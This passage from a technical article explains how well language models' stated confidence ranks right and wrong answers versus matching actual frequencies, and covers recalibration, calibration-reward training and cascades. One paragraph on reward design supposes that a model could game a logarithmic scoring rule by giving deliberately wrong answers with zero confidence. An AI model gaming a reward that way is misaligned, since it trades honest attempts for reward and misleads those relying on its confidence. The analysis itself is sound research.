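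When the researchers instead asked the same models for a number from 0 to 100, 87 per cent of the replies were 90 or higher. If accuracy on those questions was close to the 28 per cent on the 842 matched questions, the ECE of these raw numbers would be about 0.5 or more. Without recalibration, the stated confidence would be much closer to Reporter O's inflated rates than to Reporter F's accurate ones.

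Recalibration also affects the resolution figures. A separate map for each combination of model and question set can give every signal the average accuracy of that combination, which adds the same amount of resolution to each. If all three signals were recalibrated this way, the differences in resolution must come from how well they separate questions within a combination. The advantage of sampled answers would then be real, even though the ECE of the stated confidence is a poor measure of what the models report before recalibration.

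Sampling error accounts for some of the difference in ECE. The recalibrated verbal scores mostly stayed below 0.5, so they occupy about half of the 15 bins. On 842 questions, a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly over that many bins would have an ECE of about 0.03 from sampling error, close to the measured 0.037. Scores based on agreement among samples cover more of the scale, and sampling error would give them an ECE of at most about 0.04 if they were perfectly calibrated, well below the measured 0.070. The agreement scores therefore probably do misstate the rates, but by less than their measured ECE.

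Before collecting data, Ghosh and colleagues predicted that agreement would have the lowest ECE and stated confidence the highest. In their planned test, which used different sets of questions for each signal, ECEs ranged from 0.036 to 0.043, and the best and worst did not differ significantly. All the results come from five small Qwen2.5 models, so they may not hold for larger models or other families.

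The wording of the request also mattered a great deal. The numerical reports and the five labels had a rank correlation of only 0.13. In another test, the models could answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, none for a pass and minus two for a wrong answer. They passed in 27 per cent of the cases where they had reported 90 or more, even though a model that was really 90 per cent sure would expect to gain 0.7 points by answering. A model's ECE or AUROC for stated confidence could therefore change with the prompt.

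### When the best method depends on the measure

In comparisons of confidence methods, the best method for ranking outcomes is often not the best for matching frequencies. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six ways of detecting false statements on 600 responses from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Having the model evaluate its own answer gave the best AUROC (0.688), ahead of agreement among samples (0.638). Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups, had the lowest ECE (0.083).

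Semantic entropy achieved this only after a correction. It and two other methods had given right answers higher scores for likely error than wrong ones, so Cherif reversed the scores. A user without labelled examples wouldn't have known to do this. The rate of false statements also differed 37-fold between the three subject areas. The AUROCs pool all three, so they may partly reflect differences between subjects rather than between answers.

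Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, made a much larger comparison. They collected 347,496 written-out chains of reasoning from six open-weight models, covering medicine, finance, law, mathematics and general reasoning. A program or another language model judged whether each final answer was right. They then trained a range of estimators to predict this from the reasoning, without changing the models themselves, and plotted every method's AUROC against its ECE. These are six of the ten methods in their main results:

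| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder that reads the whole reasoning | 0.672 | 0.160 | 0.217 |
| The same encoder with information about the steps | 0.670 | 0.148 | 0.211 |
| Detailed graph of the steps | 0.656 | 0.175 | 0.208 |
| Simple graph of the steps | 0.653 | 0.150 | 0.216 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.603 | 0.279 | 0.307 |
| Probe applied step by step | 0.598 | 0.197 | 0.251 |

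The best method differs for each of the three measures. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe this as a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. The encoder with the best AUROC beats the encoder with the best ECE by only 0.002 in AUROC, while each encoder's AUROC varies by 0.03 or more across models. Across all ten methods, those that ranked outcomes better mostly matched frequencies better too, with a correlation of about −0.8 between AUROC and ECE.

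The tuning method helps explain this. The researchers selected settings by a combined score, with a weight of 0.6 on AUROC and 0.4 on low ECE, because selecting by AUROC alone had often produced very poor calibration in early experiments. Those experiments are better evidence that the two senses can separate than the small differences at the top of the table. Developers can improve both ranking and calibration by rewarding both, but they have no reason to expect accurate rates if they reward only ranking.

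The two weakest rankers, stated confidence and the step-by-step probe, rank answers about equally well, but the ECE of stated confidence is 0.08 higher. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, nearly every method failed in both senses. The reliability curves were almost flat, so answers with high scores were hardly more likely to be right than answers with low ones.

### Two proposed causes

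Plaut and colleagues suggest that chat training distorts the information in a model's probabilities without erasing it. For example, suppose a base model's probabilities match frequencies on two-option questions, and further training then cubes the odds. A probability of 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1, becomes 0.77, and a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.98. The scores are too high, but their order is the same, so AUROC doesn't change.

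There is good evidence that chat training makes a model's probabilities match observed frequencies less closely. The best-known early source is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite on the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards answers people prefer. They say the report found that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that further training makes calibration worse even when accuracy improves. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B supports the same conclusion.

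The evidence that the ranking survives chat training is weaker. Plaut and colleagues tested only chat models and took the comparison with base models from Kadavath and colleagues, who had studied a different series. An AUROC above 0.5 after chat training shows that some information about correctness remains, but measuring how much was lost would require the AUROC of the same models before chat training.

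Several features of chat training could cause the distortion. One is training for accuracy, which pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, as Wagner and Abend argue with the biased coin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to the conversational format, citing evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. They also blame benchmarks that score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better choice.

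The other proposed cause is that written percentages tend to cluster on a few high values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from three small open models. Fewer than 5 per cent of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence was concentrated at the top of the scale even for wrong answers.

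Clustering confidence reports on a few values can harm both senses of calibration at once. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time and uses only two values. It writes 95 per cent for 90 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones, and 85 per cent for the rest. Its average confidence is 0.94, far above its accuracy. By the shortcut for two-valued reports, its AUROC is ½(0.9 + 0.2), or 0.55, because most pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied. Using few values harms the ranking when right and wrong answers share them, but Reporter O uses only two and ranks perfectly.

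Some evidence from questions about data tables fits this account. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had a mean stated confidence of 88.9 per cent, compared with 95 to 99 per cent for other models. It was also the only one of the five models whose stated confidence ranked answers much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.812. Five models are too few to show that a wider spread caused the better ranking. The better ranking also didn't extend to the same model's P(True) scores, which had an AUROC of only 0.507.

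Distorted probabilities can still rank answers usefully, so a threshold chosen from a few labelled items can work, as it did for Plaut and colleagues. But when a model reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers, no threshold can separate them. Correcting the level of such clustered reports can even move a model from O's pattern towards F's. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained one of their models with a reward for accurate confidence, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise.

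### What is known about current frontier models

Developers publish little about the calibration of their newest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The reports all give results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gives calibration results. The two researchers describe their review as an illustration rather than a complete survey, and they may have missed isolated cases.

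Independent researchers tested some of these models in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), where 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 200 private four-option questions three times each and stated how likely each answer was to be right. Some questions needed spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some had answers a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

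Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The benchmark's other measures of confidence are ECE and the signed mean gap, so it doesn't measure ranking directly.

Murphy's decomposition still gives some information about ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7 per cent of the time, so always reporting that figure would have given it a Brier score of 0.143. Its actual reports improved on this by 0.040. The volunteer was right 70.5 per cent of the time, so a constant report would have scored 0.208, and the volunteer's actual reports improved on this by 0.103. Their Brier scores were almost the same, but the volunteer's reports improved much more on the constant report. The improvement equals resolution minus reliability,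 so the volunteer's resolution was at least 0.103. Gemini's could be anything from 0.040 to 0.143, depending on how far its reported probabilities were from the observed frequencies.

Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always reports 25 per cent. On its own, this doesn't show poor calibration in either sense. Reporter F, for example, has a Brier score of 0.24 despite perfect frequency calibration. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's result is clearer, because a model that always reported its own accuracy would score no worse than 0.25. Its reliability term must be at least 0.117, so its stated rates were far from the actual ones.

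Not all recent models are overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, and its reported confidence spread across the whole scale and was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The stronger models also reported about 25 per cent confidence on the supposedly unknowable questions but were right more often than that. Including many questions that seem impossible to answer may lower reported confidence, so this result doesn't contradict the overconfidence that Barkan and colleagues found on coding tasks.

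A published AUROC for a frontier model may also measure something other than how well the model judges its own answers. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.851 for GPT-5.5 on 200 cases. The model's scores rank the cases by the probability that a violation will be found, rather than ranking its own answers by the probability that they are right.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) raises the strongest doubts about self-knowledge in recent models. The study asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and six smaller models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways under different conditions. The predictions are rates for whole groups of questions, so they don't test whether a model can rank single items. But the study does score order and level separately, using the correlation between predicted and measured rates for order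 and the average signed error for level.

One of the nine evaluations covers capability, with a separate rate for each subject. When the models saw only a description, their predictions had a correlation of 0.06 with their actual results across subjects. When they saw the exact questions, the correlation rose to 0.43. The average results of the other models predicted a model's results much better, with a correlation of 0.83. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues made a similar comparison in people, between a person's feeling of knowing and the general difficulty of the question.

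Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in capability was specific to a model, so self-knowledge could add little in this case. Most of the variation came from some subjects being harder for every model. Across all nine evaluations, the frontier models' predictions about themselves were no more accurate than the smaller models'.

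## Improving each sense by recalibration and training

Developers can improve confidence reports by recalibration, which changes only the reported numbers, or by training, which changes the model that produces them. Recalibration takes little compute and can make reported confidence match observed frequencies, but it can't separate items that have the same score. Training can improve both this match and the ranking of outcomes, although rewarding accurate confidence doesn't reliably improve the ranking.

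### Fitting a map from scores to probabilities

To recalibrate a model, a developer sets aside a sample of items with known outcomes, fits a map from raw scores to probabilities on that sample, and applies the map to new scores. The developer has to test the map on separate items, because it can fit chance patterns in the original sample. Plaut and colleagues needed only 20 labelled questions to set a threshold, but a map usually needs more because it has to estimate accuracy across the whole range of scores.

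Platt scaling, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* describes it, fits two numbers, *a* and *b*:

new score = σ(*az* + *b*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*))

Here *z* is the raw score in log-odds, which is log(*s*/(1 − *s*)) for a score *s*. Fitting sets *a* and *b* to the values that make the known outcomes most probable. Changing *a* stretches or compresses the scores, and changing *b* moves them all up or down.

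Temperature scaling fits a single number, *T*. If the score is simply the probability of being right, this is Platt scaling with *a* = 1/*T* and *b* = 0. If the model gives a probability to each of several answer options, the method divides every option's logit *z*ⱼ, its log-probability before normalisation, by *T*:

*p*ⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) / Σₗ exp(*z*ₗ/*T*)

In temperature scaling, a temperature *T* above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. In 2017, Guo and colleagues called temperature scaling the simplest and fastest of the methods they had tried, and often the most effective.

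Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy doesn't fall as the score rises. It finds the non-decreasing step function *f* with the smallest sum of squared errors, Σ(*f*(*s*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)², where *s*ᵢ is an item's score and *y*ᵢ is its outcome. To do this, a program sorts the items by score, then merges neighbouring groups and averages their outcomes wherever the lower-scored group is more accurate, until no such pair remains.

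Fitting each method to the ten-question example gives these new scores:

| Reporter and old score | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| O, 0.99 | 1 | approaches 1 | 0.77 |
| O, 0.92 | 0 | approaches 0 | 0.65 |

As in the earlier example, recalibration doesn't change F's score but can repair O completely, here with isotonic regression. Platt scaling can get as close to 1 and 0 as we like, but it has no finite best fit, because increasing *a* always improves the fit when the scores separate the outcomes perfectly.

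Temperature scaling can't repair O. Dividing log-odds by a positive number never moves a score across 0.5, so O's wrong answers stay above it. The best fit, at a *T* of about 3.8, lowers O's Brier score from 0.339 to 0.203 but raises its ECE from 0.374 to 0.401, because the right answers are now underconfident. Temperature scaling works well when an error has multiplied all the log-odds by the same factor. In the earlier example, where training cubed a model's odds, *T* = 3 would exactly undo the change.

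### Which maps keep the order

Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores if *a* is positive, and so does temperature scaling of a single probability of being right. If *a* is negative, Platt scaling reverses the order, which would help Reporter Y.

Isotonic regression can create ties. Y's noes are more accurate than its yeses, so the method averages the two groups and gives every answer 0.6, which turns Y into F. Such ties never lower AUROC on the items used for the fit, because the method merges scores only where their order was no better than chance. They can lower it on new items if the merged scores did rank outcomes correctly but the sample was too small to show it.

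With more than two answer options, temperature scaling can also change how items rank by confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that it preserves the ranking of predictions, which refers to the options within one item. The model's top answer therefore stays the same, as does its accuracy, but the confidence in that answer depends on the probabilities of all the options. Suppose one item has probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01. Setting *T* = 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The top probabilities become 0.46 and 0.49, so the second item now has the higher confidence.

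Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, observed this effect in a typed decision model, a program that takes a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each option in one pass. He used a rule that accepts answers above a threshold, set so that at least 99 per cent of accepted answers should be right. For one model, the rule accepted 180 answers in 1,000 before temperature scaling and 277 after it. The number would hardly have changed if scaling had kept the answers in the same order.

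### Why a good fit can fail on new items

A fitted map records how accurate a model was at each score on the old items, and those accuracies change if the base rate, the share of answers that are right, changes. Suppose a model states 90 per cent confidence in 80 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones, and 70 per cent confidence in the rest. On a labelled sample with a base rate of 0.6, the answers given 90 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time and those given 70 per cent are right 30 per cent of the time, so the map converts the two scores to 0.8 and 0.3. On a harder set with a base rate of 0.2, the same pattern of scores gives accuracies of 0.4 and 0.07, so the recalibrated scores are far too high, although AUROC is 0.75 on both sets.

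If the developer knows the new base rate, they can easily correct the scores. The odds of being right have fallen from 1.5 to 0.25, a factor of six, so dividing the odds of each recalibrated score by six gives corrected scores of 0.4 and 0.07. This works only if the model still gives each of its two values to the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong answers as before. A change of topic may well alter those shares.

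A map can also be correct on average because opposite errors cancel, as with the constant report of 0.6 for history and chemistry. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, describe a model that is underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about citations in functional analysis. If the model gives both kinds of answer the same score, a map that uses only the score must treat them identically, so it can't reduce one error without increasing the other.

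Brom's audit contains evidence of both failures. He compared versions of Laya, whose weights are public, with Jev 1.13, which is available only through its vendor's interface. The models chose the intent of requests to a digital assistant from five options. Brom used 1,000 requests to fit the temperatures and another 1,000 to report results, which for Portuguese were:

| System | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling | Highest ECE in one scenario | AUROC |
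|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.020 | not applied | 0.077 | 0.905 |
| Laya multilingual | 0.110 | 0.045 | 0.312 | 0.825 |
| Laya typed-decisions | 0.158 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.818 |
| Laya multilingual, trained further on such requests | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.083 | 0.928 |

Laya multilingual had its ECE of 0.312 on requests about dates and times, one of the audit's scenarios, or request types. Sampling error explains part of that figure, as Brom acknowledges. Scenarios could have as few as 30 requests, and at that size even perfectly calibrated scores spread evenly over his 15 bins would have an ECE of about 0.2. The highest of many noisy figures also tends to be too high. Still, an overall ECE of 0.045 is weak evidence about calibration in any one scenario. The audit gives AUROC only for each system as a whole, so it doesn't show whether confidence ranks answers within a scenario.

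Rounding can also limit recalibration. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers give one option a probability of exactly 1.00. No temperature can change a probability of 1, so Brom left Jev's scores as they were.

Calibration on one task didn't carry over to others. Jev's ECE was 0.076 on news headlines, 0.162 on ratings of political claims and 0.171 on the sentiment of financial tweets. Laya's ECE was between 0.006 and 0.048 after Brom trained it for each of these tasks and fitted a new temperature on labelled items from that task.

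Across 52 language versions of the same requests, Jev's ECE stayed between 0.009 and 0.030. But a threshold set in English to give 95 per cent accuracy among accepted answers reliably did so in only 8 of the 51 other versions. Accuracy among accepted answers was 96.2 per cent in English, which left a margin of 1.2 percentage points, less than half the highest ECE. Typing errors had a similar effect. A single well-chosen typo changed 27.5 per cent of 200 Portuguese decisions by the further-trained Laya. Half of the decisions that Brom's typos changed had originally had a probability of 0.9999 or more.

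Rankings can fail under shift too. Brom cites work by Fadli and colleagues on Indonesian regional languages, where Jev's calibration error didn't grow but its ranking of its own errors got worse. A developer who monitored only ECE would have missed the change.

Refitting the map from confidence to accuracy as conditions change helps only partly. Brom simulated streams of requests in which new kinds of request appeared or some labels swapped meaning. With a frozen system, accuracy among accepted answers was below 95 per cent in 94 and 96 per cent of the periods after these changes, respectively. Re-estimating accuracy at each confidence level from recent labels cut these figures to 57 and 38 per cent.

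### Separate corrections for groups

Multicalibration, as defined earlier, requires level match within each group:

E[outcome − score | score = *p* and the item is in group *g*] = 0

for every score *p* and every chosen group *g*. An item can belong to several groups, such as mathematics questions and questions at high-school level, so fitting a separate map for each group isn't enough. A correction for one group may disturb another.

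Detommaso and colleagues' basic algorithm handles this by repeated correction. It rounds the scores to a grid and finds the combination of score and group that contributes most to the squared error, given both its size and its gap. It moves all the scores in that combination by the average gap, then searches again. Each correction lowers the Brier score, apart from rounding effects, and the algorithm stops when every group's error is small enough.

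They formed groups by clustering questions with similar meanings, or by asking a language model yes/no questions such as whether a prompt was about mathematics. They recalibrated P(True) scores from four older models. On mathematics questions from MMLU, the average squared gap between score and accuracy was 0.159 before recalibration, 0.025 after a single Platt-style map and 0.023 after their version of multicalibration. Multicalibration had a lower error than the single map in all 16 subject areas, but often only slightly. The largest part of the error was common to all subjects, so one map could remove it.

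Multicalibration is prone to overfitting when groups are small. On MMLU as a whole, the basic algorithm had a Brier score of 0.252, worse than the single map's 0.228. The improved version corrected larger ranges of scores at once and stopped when the error on separate data stopped falling. Its Brier score was 0.225. Detommaso and colleagues also limit their guarantee to prompts that resemble the calibration sample, so multicalibration doesn't remove the problem of distribution shift.

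Group corrections can improve the ranking across groups. In the two-subject benchmark, they would change a constant report of 0.6 to 0.9 for history and 0.3 for chemistry. This would raise the pooled AUROC from 0.5 to 0.81 but wouldn't improve the ranking within either subject. The gain comes from using each question's subject, which the original score didn't reflect.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

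Reinforcement learning has a model produce many responses, gives each one a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. Training for correctness usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues at MIT introduced an alternative called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model states a confidence *c* with its answer, and the reward is the outcome *z* minus the squared error of the confidence:

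reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

If an answer has a chance *p* of being right, its expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*² = *p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

The best confidence is therefore *c* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gets a higher expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score would not work in place of the squared error, although it also rewards honest probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model could avoid the logarithmic penalty by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence. An honest attempt with an even chance of success would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would get 0. Under RLCR, the honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.25.

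The best possible policy under RLCR would improve calibration in both senses, because it would report each answer's own chance of being right. Training can lower the penalty without reaching that policy. Suppose a model is right 60 per cent of the time and always reports 0.95. Its average penalty is 0.3625. Reporting 0.6 every time would cut this to 0.24 but wouldn't improve ranking. To reduce the penalty further, the model would have to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

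### Confidence values the model rarely tries

Wang, Luo and colleagues got the result described earlier, in which ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise, by using RLCR to train Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. In their detailed curves for RLCR and two related methods, ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, while AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

Their explanation concerns how training adjusts confidence values. Suppose the model can write several values, and writes value *i* with probability πᵢ. Let *u*ᵢ be the average reward for that value and *J* the average reward over all values. The gradient for value *i*, which determines how strongly training changes the model's tendency to write it, is

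πᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *J*)

A value that the model almost never writes gets almost no gradient, however good it would be. Suppose an answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the model writes 0.95 with probability 0.99 and 0.3 with probability 0.01. The gradient for 0.3 is about 0.004. If the model wrote both values equally often, the gradient would be about 0.106, or about 25 times as large. The training used eight responses per question, and in this example all eight would contain 0.95 about 92 per cent of the time.

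The trained model's behaviour is consistent with this. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath, a harder set of problems, than on MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 points lower. The proof shows that change is slow when one value dominates, but it doesn't rule out the model learning a good ranking from a few values.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training on examples before reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60 per cent of the responses to a question were right, the target was 0.8 for the right ones and 0.3 for the wrong ones. These targets average 0.6, the success rate, and no wrong response has a higher target than a right one. The researchers picked equal numbers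 of responses for each target value so that the model practised using the whole scale. It learned confidence from all these responses, but reasoning and answers only from the right ones.

They tested the result on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight benchmarks of general reasoning and factual questions. These are their own averages:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
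|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

RLCR without CalibSFT improved AUROC on these benchmarks, so the claim that it fails to improve ranking holds only for the training curves. The difference may arise because training kept only questions with both right and wrong responses. If the curves come from those questions, they leave out the very easy and very hard ones, which are the easiest to tell apart on a benchmark.

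Adding CalibSFT improved average AUROC and ECE for all five reinforcement-learning methods in the study. It lowered ECE in 61 of the 80 combinations of method and benchmark. Used alone, though, CalibSFT lowered AUROC outside mathematics, even though it nearly halved ECE. It also raised ECE on easy school mathematics from 0.03 to 0.31, probably because balanced targets trained the model to predict about as much failure as success. Later training with RLCR removed that error.

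It is less clear that the wider range of values caused the better ranking. Without the balancing step, the model concentrated on far fewer values, but its AUROC before reinforcement learning was slightly higher (0.817 versus 0.799 with balancing). CalibSFT also gives the model examples of right and wrong responses with different confidence, which could improve the ranking by itself.

### New information about the item

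When recalibration has put the scores in the best order they allow, a better ranking requires information that they don't contain. A trained correctness predictor combines such information in a model fitted to past outcomes. In its simplest form it is Platt scaling with more inputs:

P(right) = σ(*b* + *a*₁*z* + *a*₂ × agreement + *a*₃ × probe output)

Agreement here means how often repeated samples give the same answer. Two answers with the same stated confidence can get different scores once agreement is included. If Reporter F's right answers recurred in nine of ten samples and its wrong ones in four, adding agreement would raise AUROC from 0.5 to 1.0. If its wrong answers recurred as often as its right ones, AUROC would stay at 0.5.

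The predictor can also be a separate language model that reads the question, the answer or the whole reasoning. Kadavath and colleagues' value head and Khanmohammadi and colleagues' text encoders are correctness predictors. Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that such predictors may learn only which questions are hard in general, but even then they can still rank items usefully. Like any fitted map, they can become unreliable when a new topic or an update to the model makes past outcomes a poor guide.

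The input limits accuracy. For each item, some answer has the highest chance of being right given what the system can see, and Brom proves that no way of selecting items can raise accuracy above the average of those chances. He may have reached this limit with political claims, where models had to choose one of six truth ratings from the statement alone. Among the 100 answers with the highest confidence, Jev was right on 50 per cent and the further-trained Laya on 60 per cent.

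Averaging the two models' probabilities raised this to 67 per cent, which shows that each model captured some information the other lacked. Adding the speaker's record of past ratings made no detectable difference to accuracy. Brom had to discard one version of that record because it revealed the labels of training items to the models, an easy mistake to make when a predictor learns from past outcomes. When the models classified claims only as on the true or the false side, 95 to 97 per cent of the 100 most confident answers were right, but the answers were less informative.

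## Which sense routing and cascades need

A router, in the strict sense, chooses which model should handle an item before any answer exists, so it can use only in-advance scores. A cascade has a cheap model answer first and escalates doubtful items to a costlier one. It can base that decision on the cheap model's answer, but it has to pay for that answer even on items it escalates. Some systems do both. In *RouteNLP* (2026), a router assigns each query to one of several tiers of models, and the query moves up a tier if the chosen model's token probabilities show too much uncertainty.

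Whether such a system needs discriminatory or frequency calibration depends on the rule by which it passes items on.

### Three decision rules

A budget rule escalates a fixed share of the items, such as the least confident 40 per cent. It needs only a good ranking. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores keeps their order, so the rule escalates the same items even if every score is far too high.

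A price rule escalates an item when the expected gain exceeds the cost. Let *p* be the small model's chance of being right, *q* the larger model's chance and *c* the cost of escalating, with a right answer worth 1. Keeping the small model's answer is worth *p* and escalating is worth *q* − *c*, so the rule escalates when

*p* < *q* − *c*

The number on the right comes from prices and the larger model's accuracy, not from the other items' scores. The small model's score therefore has to be a probability, which requires frequency calibration.

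A router that chooses among several models needs their confidence scores to be on a common scale. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95, while another is right 80 per cent of the time and always gives 0.8. A router that picks the model with the higher confidence sends every question to the first and gets 60 per cent of the answers right instead of 80. Better ranking within each model wouldn't by itself solve this, because the router compares scores across models.

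### The ten-question example with a larger model

Suppose a larger model has a 90 per cent chance of answering each of the ten questions correctly, escalating a question costs 0.1, and, for now, the small model's answers are free. An escalated question is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, so the price rule escalates every question where the small model's answer scores below 0.8.

| Reporter | Price rule | Exactly four escalations |
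|---|---|---|
| F (always 0.6) | 8.0 | 6.8 on average |
| O (0.99 or 0.92) | 6.0 | 9.2 |
| O, with a cut fitted at 0.95 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Y (yes = 1, no = 0) | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Under the price rule with F's scores, all ten questions go to the larger model, which earns 10 × 0.8 = 8.0. O's scores are all above 0.8, so none go to the larger model and the six right answers earn 6.0. If a developer has used labelled items to fit a cutoff of 0.95 for O's scores, the six right answers are kept and the four questions answered wrongly go to the larger model, which earns 6 + 4 × 0.8 = 9.2 in total.

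With exactly four escalations, the system uses O's scores to escalate the four wrong answers and again earns 9.2. F's scores are all tied, so the system chooses at random. It keeps six answers, of which 3.6 are right on average, and earns 3.6 + 3.2 = 6.8. F is therefore the better reporter under the price rule, and O is better under the budget rule. With Y's scores, the system escalates four right answers under either rule, which is worse than never escalating.

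The price rule doesn't need an ECE near 0. If O reported 0.79 instead of 0.92 for its wrong answers, its ECE would still be 0.322, but it would earn 9.2, because both of its scores would be on the correct side of 0.8. If the cost of escalating rose to 0.2, the cut would drop to 0.7 and O would fail again, because 0.79 is above 0.7. Someone who doesn't know future prices needs scores that are accurate over the whole range where the cut might fall.

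Frequency calibration protects against losses under the price rule, but ranking produces the gains. If scores have level match, an item with score *p* earns the larger of *p* and 0.8 on average. Average earnings are then

E[max(*p*, 0.8)]

This is at least the mean of *p*, which keeping everything earns, and at least 0.8, which escalating everything earns. F earns exactly 0.8. If we correct O's scores to 1 and 0, the formula gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 per question. Because the maximum is a convex function, a reporter that is more refined in DeGroot and Fienberg's sense never earns less than a less refined one.

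### Experiments with a fitted cut

Developers often fit the cutoff on items with known outcomes. The scale of the scores then matters much less, because the fitting compensates for any strictly increasing distortion of them.

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested cascades for Khan Academy, a non-profit education organisation. The models made 2,100 decisions about whether a high-school student showed a particular kind of understanding in a conversation about mathematics. Each small model gave its judgement and its confidence as a percentage. Burleigh tried every cutoff from 0.01 to 0.99 and chose the cheapest one that kept agreement with human raters within 0.02 of the larger model's. Burleigh measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

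| Small model | AUROC | ECE | Escalated | Kappa, small model | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.042 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.757 | 0.073 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.678 | 0.097 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 |

The cascades cost 76, 49 and 81 per cent less than using the larger model for everything. Only the Gemini cascade was measurably less accurate than its larger model. Flash-Lite gave only three distinct confidence values, and no confidence threshold brought the cascade's accuracy within 0.02 of the larger model's.

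The three small models come out in the same order on AUROC and ECE, so the table alone can't show whether ranking outcomes or matching frequencies mattered. But Burleigh's method for choosing the cutoff depends only on the order of the scores, which suggests that ranking mattered.

Burleigh attributes the high escalation rate of GPT-5.4 nano to underconfidence, but this explanation doesn't fit the method. Lowering every score by 0.06 would lower the chosen cut by 0.06 and escalate the same decisions. The gap in kappa between nano and its larger model was 0.093, the widest of the three, and nano's ranking was weaker than Haiku's. Ties may also have contributed. The chosen cut gave a kappa of 0.763 when 0.750 would have been enough, so every cut that escalated fewer decisions must have given a kappa below 0.750. We would expect such a jump in kappa if many decisions shared one confidence value.

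Underconfidence would matter if someone set the cutoff at, say, 0.8 without using labelled data. Burleigh also points out that a cutoff tuned in one setting is more likely to work in another if the scores are frequency-calibrated.

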